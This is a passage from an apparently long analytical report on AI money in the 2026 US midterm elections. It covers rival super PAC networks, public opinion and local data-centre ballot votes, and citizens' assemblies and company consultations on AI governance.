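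Bores came a close second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores.

Leading the Future succeeded if its aim was to keep Bores out of Congress. But the network also wanted fewer members of Congress like him, and the winner, Lasher, may suit it even less because, unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, who proposed the scheme of private overseers and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to a press report on the website of the advocacy group Encode AI.

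Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, thinks Leading the Future's attack helped Bores. He told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The money spent in Bores's favour explains his rise equally well, though he might have attracted less of it if nobody had attacked him. It is also unclear whether either network decided the result. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor.

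Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that it would attack anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show that it would defend such people. A legislator watching the New York race could have learned that sponsoring an AI bill brings $8 million of hostile advertising, or that it brings $19 million of support and national fame.

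### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called her heavily favoured in August and noted that Democrats had not won a Senate election in the state since 1998.

In a debate that month, Graham said "We need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that an outside group supporting Andrews ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign. The claim loosely described donors who were venture capitalists and an OpenAI executive,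 but it turned the donation into an argument against Graham. By late October, a New York Times/Siena poll had the race tied at 48% each.

Democrat Annie Andrews won South Carolina's Senate race, according to the Associated Press's projection (Broderick, 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*). With about 86% of the expected vote counted, she led by about 51% to 47% (Raw Story, 2026, *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina*). President Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). If her final margin was close to that count, the state swung about 22 points toward the Democrats in two years.

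Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the federal filings that Gage cites. Neither sum could plausibly have caused a swing of 22 points, but the money might still have lost Graham votes by making Andrews's attack more believable. But Graham had defended data centres herself, and Andrews also campaigned on living costs, the war with Iran and health care. The election result can't show how much each of these mattered.

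### What the published totals count

Estimates of AI spending on the 2026 elections run from about $50 million to well over $100 million. They differ because they cover different groups and were made at different times. Transformer (2026), a publication about AI policy, adds up independent expenditures, the money super PACs report spending for or against candidates. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White, covers cryptocurrency companies as well as AI.

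| Source of the count | What it covers | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouhandeh | Direct spending by pro-AI and AI-sceptic groups | 30 October | About $50 million |
| Transformer, quoted by Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs | 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, quoted by Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November | $79 million |
| Tech Influence Watch | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, general election only | Election night | $112 million |

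The last figure, from White's *Election results*, is easy to mistake for a total for AI. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts the two industries' spending over the whole election cycle at $250 million, including $170 million from cryptocurrency. That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million Stan reports. The most reliable range for AI alone is therefore $72 million to $80 million.

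AI money was about 2% of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). It was large in a few races and barely noticeable in most.

More of the money came from groups that favour stronger safeguards or oppose the industry ($44.4 million of Transformer's total) than from groups that favour light rules ($27.9 million). Rouhandeh reports the opposite, with $29 million from pro-AI groups and $21 million from sceptics. But Rogelberg had already reported nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" groups in June, using Transformer's data, so Rouhandeh's count must leave out some groups that Transformer includes.

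All these figures probably understate the industry's political spending. Rouhandeh's figure excludes nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this practice breaks disclosure rules. If those corporations don't disclose what they paid for, trackers can't easily assign the money to particular races.

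### Win rates in a wave year

By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, one lost and two had not yet faced voters. In November it lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

A win rate is a poor measure of a group's influence if the group mostly backs favourites. A super PAC that supports 90 candidates with a 98% chance of winning and ten with a 50% chance can expect about 93 wins, even if its money changes nothing. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that was a model for the AI networks, boasted of a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

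The AI networks also mostly avoided close races in the general election. In Sledge's analysis, published five days before the vote, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. This finding depends partly on what counts as contested. White treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning to one party. By that standard, a race such as Graham's can change from safe to competitive after donors first commit but before people vote.

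The table below sorts the general-election results that Gage reports by party, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, candidates backed | One won | Three lost |
| Public First, candidates backed | Four won | One won, four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, candidates opposed | One lost | Nine lost |

The two populist groups claim to have defeated all 11 of their targets. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the total counts him twice and covers ten people.

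A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of their AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most Republicans in close races lost, whichever AI network supported them. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. His victory and Bores's defeat don't show that California voters wanted an AI law more than New York voters did.

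A wave like this can hide the effect of AI money. Suppose the money adds two points to a candidate's margin and the national mood moves every race eight points towards the Democrats. A Republican with AI money who would otherwise have won by five points loses by one, and a Democrat with AI money who would otherwise have lost by five wins by five. The money seems to have helped only the Democrat, though it added two points in both races.

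Donors also choose where to spend, which makes the comparison harder. If they rush to help candidates who are in trouble, many of those candidates will lose even if the money wins votes. Rouhandeh interpreted the spending on Graham this way, as a desperate attempt by the industry to keep its allies. Three competitive losses are too few to show whether the donations were useless or came too late.

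Primaries offer a somewhat better test, because a national swing between the parties doesn't affect a contest within one of them. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who led by a little over 1,000 votes on election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She won, and the race was close enough that the money may have been decisive. In Texas, American Mission paid for almost half the advertising supporting Gober, a Republican who won a crowded primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). But AI and cryptocurrency groups also "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026).

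### How AI divides each party

Members of Congress have begun to divide by party on data centres. Rouhandeh describes a Newsweek scorecard that rates every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Scores on AI policy as a whole are much more mixed.

Gage divides the participants into six factions, most of which don't fit neatly inside a party. The "Tech Right", which includes Leading the Future's donors, wants rapid development and federal preemption. "MAGA Populists" support Trump but distrust large technology companies and have turned against data centres. Each wants the Republican Party to adopt its view. Senator Josh Hawley and the governors who fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had shown the strength of the populist position before the campaign began.

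Democrats disagree too. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, and he leans towards the boosters on the Newsweek scorecard. Guardrails Alliance spent money to defeat another Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Before the midterms, GZERO Media observed that the party had not yet agreed on a coherent AI strategy. Gage's other three factions are safety advocates, who work with both parties; an AI ethics group, which has influence but spent nothing on candidates; and pragmatists, who focus on the text of bills.

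These divisions produced some odd alliances. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. A voter who wanted stricter AI rules and used the groups' spending as a guide would have voted Republican there and Democratic in most other close races.

Disagreement within the parties makes a bipartisan law easier to pass, because some members of each party could join the other side's majority. The election may have made this less likely. Public First spent money on Republicans to keep support for safeguards from becoming a Democratic position, but four of the five Gage names lost. The populist groups, by contrast, want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. This might produce a more determined majority in the House, but a bill would still need the votes of Republican senators,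 who would have more reason to refuse if AI safety had become their opponents' slogan.

### Whether the money failed

Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported the remark on 5 October. He spoke a month before the general election, so he can't have been judging its results. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from a super PAC that had upset its employees, though he may still be right.

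The results further supported that opinion. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories, on a night when voters also rejected data centres in local ballots. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* makes the stronger claim that the money harmed those who spent it. The best evidence for this comes from South Carolina and Manhattan, but it is thin, because Graham might have lost and Bores might have done well without the spending.

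Election results may be the wrong measure of these groups' influence, however, because a legislator might drop an AI bill for fear of an $8 million campaign against her. Leading the Future would then get what it wants without spending anything, and no tracker would record her decision. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that their losses have greatly reduced it. The same probably applies to AI groups, whose reputation was newer and rested on fewer victories.

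Legislators' actions in 2026 suggest that the threat was weak. Illinois enacted its audit law two weeks after Bores lost, and members of Congress proposed three strict bills within a month of the general election. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest after months of public defiance over AI safety, according to Axios. These cases are evidence against the idea that most politicians were afraid, but they don't show how many quieter ones decided that AI regulation was not worth the trouble.

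The money probably had more influence on candidates who were still looking for support. The Texas Tribune found that many candidates backed by AI super PACs express approval of the technology on their campaign websites. Some surely held that view already, which would be why the groups chose them. But a newcomer in a crowded primary can see what kind of statement attracts half a million dollars, and has a reason to keep making it once elected.

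Donors can also seek access to people already in power. Tech Policy Press reports that the Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, the same amount they gave to Leading the Future. Trackers of AI-focused groups exclude this gift because Trump's committee has many other purposes. Such a gift might help a company get a hearing at the White House whatever happens in congressional races. Brockman signed the White House accord in September, but a large donation was not a condition of being invited, since Amodei also signed and the administration had blacklisted his company.

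Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and promised that "2028 will show who actually cares". It could easily raise more. The $79 million that AI groups spent equals about ten hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the donors don't give more in 2028, they will have shown that they share Altman's opinion.

### Rival donors as a check on one another

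Concentrated economic power may seem less worrying when the people who hold it oppose each other. Without Public First, a legislator who wrote an AI law would have faced Leading the Future with little help. Bores had almost $19 million in support, more than twice what his attackers spent. The two groups' rivalry also publicised both sides' arguments about a law that most voters would otherwise never have heard of.

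But this protection applies only where the donors disagree. Both networks accept that private companies will keep building more capable AI, and neither has an interest in supporting a ban on superintelligence or a break-up of the largest companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic want the same thing, as when both supported the Illinois law, they may have no wealthy opponent. A legislator who offends both networks is attacked by both without getting money from either.

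The check also depends on a few people's decisions. Brockman halved his family's contribution without explaining why to voters, and Amodei or Anthropic could stop giving just as suddenly. Nobody elected either side to speak for the public. Even the candidate who defied both AI networks in Manhattan had a billionaire's help, though voters were free to reject that influence too.

The populist groups are more independent, because teachers and academics fund part of the groups' work through unions and associations. But the groups also take donations from AI companies' employees, and they mainly tried to defeat candidates, most of whom were likely to lose that year. They could show more independence by opposing a popular Democrat who takes the industry's money when that might lose their party a seat.

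## Public opinion and the votes on data centres

AI groups spent about $79 million trying to elect their allies to Congress in 2026, though most voters in both parties already agreed that AI needs more regulation. On 3 November, dozens of American towns and counties voted on whether to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and almost all chose to do so.

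### How far voters agree

The broadest evidence on what people want from AI rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked how strongly people agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

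They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. Government control and international rules each raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by only about three points.

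Left-right ideology made no difference to whether people wanted regulation or which design they preferred. American respondents favoured safety and government control, and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that politics did matter in Germany. They used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people to build a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which side people planned to vote for, and on whether they thought the EU's planned AI law was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The second link is unsurprising, because someone who finds one AI law too strict is likely to be wary of others. The researchers also assumed that politics could shape views on regulation but not the reverse.

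The results may differ because the German survey asked about an actual law, on which parties could take sides, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals had no sponsors. An American experiment suggests that a plan's sponsor affects support for it. In E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, half of respondents supported a plan to build more data centres in the United States, including 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters. Support was lower when the question presented the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI.

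American polls that report results by party find a gap between the parties, but on most questions a majority of each party takes the same side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether they supported or opposed new data centres in their area. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more or less regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" and gave safety and innovation as the choices.

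Two more surveys in the table asked only about data centres in people's own communities. One is a University of Massachusetts survey that its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The other is the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
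|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September | Prioritise safety | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more AI regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose a local data centre | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Talking Points Memo, August | Oppose a local data centre | 76% | 67% | 52% |
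| CBS News, November | Oppose a local data centre | 87% | 78% | 62% |

On regulation, Democrats and Republicans differ by only 7 points when asked about safety, but by 22 points when asked about what the government has done. Party loyalty probably explains part of that difference, since Republicans were judging their own party's administration. Even so, 58% of Republicans said it had done too little. A Republican legislator who votes for an AI rule would have the support of most of her party's voters, unlike the legislator in the earlier example of sorted opinion.

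Americans agree less on whether to slow AI down. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But in a Politico poll cited in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), respondents split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of supporters of his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause.

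### Whether the partisan gap is growing

There is little sign that the parties are moving apart on regulation. The share of Americans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little was the same in summer as in spring, so the parties could have moved apart only by moving in opposite directions. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

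The gap between the parties on data centres has probably grown, although both have moved towards opposition. An earlier poll, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, found that 36% of Americans would support a data centre in their community and 32% would oppose it. Among Republicans, supporters outnumbered opponents by 15 points. By the summer of 2026 most Republicans were opposed. Opposition rose faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, which describes a Politico poll from July. The gap in the table also widens from 15 points in early summer to 25 on election day, but the figures come from three different polls, and people who vote may differ from those who don't.

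Republican politicians followed their voters in turning against data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, which went from mostly positive about data centres in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Republican candidates were more negative than Democrats. The Newsweek scorecard, by contrast, rated Republicans in Congress as much friendlier to data centres, but it covered sitting members rather than candidates. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be a global centre for AI data centres, but he paused them in September, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. New York, a Democratic state, had already done the same.

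### What was on the ballots

In March 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five local votes on data centres planned for the year. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by November there were 41 in ten states, and that the industry lost 40 of them. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures, of which the industry lost 46. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so the six extra measures in Lundry's count must be in other states.

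Lundry's count gives the results by type of measure. The last column shows the average vote share for the side that wanted to restrict data centres.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
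| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Most of the size limits were 25 megawatts, the same threshold as in a proposed statewide ban in Ohio, so local campaigners may have borrowed the figure. The limit would exclude any large AI facility. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, could use up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times the limit.

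Across all 47 measures, about 73% of some 260,000 votes went to the restrictive side. These voters were not representative of the country, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if a developer is interested or residents are already worried. But the defeats for data centres were too large and widespread to blame on a few badly planned projects.

The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. By Lundry's count, about three quarters of the 430 people who voted there rejected a measure that would have required the city to hold a public hearing and get an independent review before approving any large industrial project. The ballot question did not mention data centres, and some opponents may have disliked the extra procedure. Other procedural rules passed narrowly. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning won just 53% of the vote, even though it was the only way to get a say over a data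 centre planned at an old power plant.

Republican and Democratic areas both voted for restrictions. Morgan County, Illinois, which Trump won easily in 2024, voted 88% for restricting data centres. Alhambra, a Democratic city near Los Angeles, voted 83% to secure its existing ban. The median vote for restrictions in Lundry's count was 77%. In a town where 60% of voters are Republicans, reaching that figure would require the votes of at least about 62% of the Republicans, even if everyone else voted for the restriction.

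The effect on party loyalty is less clear. An analysis by the group Humans First found that Republican counties with data centre projects swung away from the party in the midterms, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Republicans lost ground in most of the country that year, so the swing suggests an effect only if it was larger than in similar counties without such projects.

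### Four votes in Wilmington

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. Over the summer the developer's deal reportedly fell through, but voters still overturned every rezoning, by about 80%, Lundry reports.

The deal had already collapsed before the vote, so residents weren't turning down a project that was ready to pay taxes and hire people. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what they would give up than the margin suggests, and better evidence of how they felt about the council's decision. In Piqua, where Meta's project was still active, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

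Residents of Wilmington campaigned by petition, as did people elsewhere. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a citizens' initiative now requires voters to approve any project above $450 million on one site, where a developer had proposed a data centre that Ballotpedia (2026) values at $8 billion. Stan's total for AI super PACs covers only races for Congress, so it doesn't show what developers spent on the local votes.

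Wilmington's voters decided only what could be built on 546 acres, not whether outside evaluators should test AI models or whether the companies should slow down. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone who wants the United States to build it first can both vote against a nearby data centre, but their agreement would end if they had to write an AI law together.

Enough refusals could still slow AI development. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. But a developer that is refused in one town can try another, and a shortage of computing power would hold back a careful company as much as a reckless one. Local bans also set no safety condition that a company could meet to get them lifted.

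### Electricity, water or AI

The Annenberg survey suggests that fear of AI does little to explain the votes against data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64% and 60%. Between spring and summer, local opposition also rose by 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

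Opinion depends more on how close the data centres would be. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. AI would affect these voters in the same way wherever the data centres were built, but noise, water use and the loss of farmland are local.

Electricity prices are the most common complaint in some polls. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot, 23% named higher bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% strain on the grid, 15% harm from AI itself and 13% water use. OpenAI, which paid for the survey, would rather people argued about power bills than about its products. But the University of Massachusetts researchers also found many local concerns when they let people answer in their own words, with 28% mentioning the environment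 and 15% their quality of life.

Bills can't fully explain the opposition, because if they did, compensation should help. Trump's "data center dividend", a plan to pay residents, appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Some of the anger is about fairness. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who said rural voters resented officials for closing schools while giving billions to data centres. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians who weren't listening affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

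Electricity, water and land use explain the votes on data centres better than concern about AI does, though AI was probably a reason for a minority. Environmental worry also links concern about these resources with concern about AI. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

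### How much AI mattered in the election

Polls give mixed evidence on whether AI was a major issue in the midterms. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that in NBC's October poll, only 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue.

The questions measure different things. An exit poll that asks about each issue separately lets voters call all of them important. In NBC's exit poll, the share of voters who called an issue crucial or major was 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centres. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues. A question about the single most important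 issue, by contrast, doesn't capture a voter's second concern. NBC's poll also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many of the 56% were thinking about power bills.

TrueDot tested how much the wording matters by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and put the second question only to people who said yes. In that half, the share was 33%. The first wording implied some influence, and giving people an easy way to say there was none cut the share reporting it by about two fifths. OpenAI's money can't easily explain that difference, because both halves were random samples from the same survey.

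Votes are better evidence than either kind of question. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But so many Democrats won that year that the issue may have made little difference.

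### Why agreement may not become law

Most voters think Trump's administration and Congress do not take the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Few seem likely to vote on the issue, which would let legislators ignore the majority's view. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritise in 2027, 38% chose the economy, 27% grocery prices and 10% data centres.

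Voters' preferences are also vague. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the midpoint, so supporters of almost any AI law could claim public backing. Answers also depend on the options offered. Americans in that study preferred government control to control by technology firms, but when Navigator let people choose experts independent of both, they trusted those experts most. The two thirds who want "more regulation" might accept anything from an annual audit to a limit on how fast models improve. Citizens' panels try to make people weigh the drawbacks of each option, which polls rarely do.

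The opponents of a strict AI law know exactly what they want, which helps them in Congress but did not help them in Wilmington. Olson's argument about small groups explains both outcomes. A data centre puts many of its burdens on a few thousand neighbours, who can meet, collect signatures and force a vote. A federal AI law would spread its benefits across the whole population, while most of its costs would fall on a few companies with lobbyists and super PACs. The United States also has no national referendum, so supporters of such a law cannot bypass Congress as Wilmington's residents bypassed their council.

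## Citizens' assemblies and company-run public consultations

Polls are a poor guide to what AI rules should say. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that even the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77% across five differently worded national polls in 2026. Public deliberation aims for a more useful answer by giving a small group of citizens time, information and a specific problem to work on.

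### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected at random to resemble the wider population, who study an issue and recommend policies. Organisers usually invite a large random sample and then hold a lottery among the people who accept, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on using such panels to govern personal data. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and vote. In a version called a deliberative poll, researchers ask members the same questions before and after the discussion. Ideally they also question a control group that did not take part, to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of news during the same period.

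In spring 2026 Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held what was apparently the first American assembly on AI, to decide how the county government should use it. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that organisers sent letters to thousands of residents and chose a representative group from those who replied, including a retired engineer, a teacher and a trainee police officer. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare.

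Over three weekends, members questioned academics and AI company leaders and studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. They also acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack and struggling with an AI operator that was slow to understand. Then they drafted proposals and voted anonymously. Proposals needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a board of independent experts, residents and staff to oversee the county's systems. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

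KNKX counts 29 members, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work on the first weekend. If both figures are right, more than a quarter dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

An election could not have produced these recommendations, because a voter who wants an oversight board has to choose a candidate along with that candidate's views on everything else. A poll could have asked whether people want oversight, but the assembly also had to work out what that oversight would involve. One group proposed that the county stop using any system whose error rate in an audit was above 15%, while others argued for a limit closer to 5%.

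However, a panel this small cannot measure public opinion precisely. If a population is evenly split on a question, a random group of 29 has about a 26% chance of containing at least 18 people on the same side. Balancing the group by age or party reduces the risk, but people willing to give up three weekends may still be unusual. The reasons a panel gives are therefore more informative than its percentages.

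### What the companies tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people submit short statements and vote on other people's statements but not reply to them, so they did not deliberate in the usual sense. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and used it to train a test model. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the public's version led to less biased answers in some areas.

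The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In its 2024 technical description of Claude 3, the company credited the exercise with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

Meta's community forums were closer to a deliberative poll. In 2022 the company worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. It held two more on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. In the 2023 forum, most participants in each country accepted chatbots that act like humans or reuse past conversations, as long as users know. This was convenient for Meta, which was building chatbots with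 human-like personalities. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she names no product that Meta changed because of them.

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. The teams found that opinions changed often and that a small group with strong views could make compromise difficult. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never came close to using OpenAI's reach. OpenAI followed the programme in August 2025 by comparing the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It decided which differences to act on and revised some passages.

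Consultations have since grown larger but not more deliberative. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. The exercise was closer to market research than to a citizens' assembly, because it included only people who already used the product and they did not discuss their answers with one another.

### Assemblies outside the companies

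Universities and governments have begun to hold panels of their own. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Brussels regional government planned an assembly of about 65 residents on responsible digital technology for autumn 2026 (Hannaert, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, 2026).

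In other countries, citizens' assemblies on AI have only been recommended. An Irish parliamentary committee proposed one in December 2025 and again in June 2026, when its vice-chair was still urging the government to set it up (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in Britain. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, want a global assembly to address AI, but the one they describe was starting with climate change.

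These panels have had little to do with the disputes between frontier companies. Snohomish County can decide when its staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, but it cannot tell Microsoft how to train its models. The bodies with power over the speed of AI development, such as Congress and the companies' boards, have not asked a citizens' assembly to consider it.

### Whether deliberation reduces partisan division

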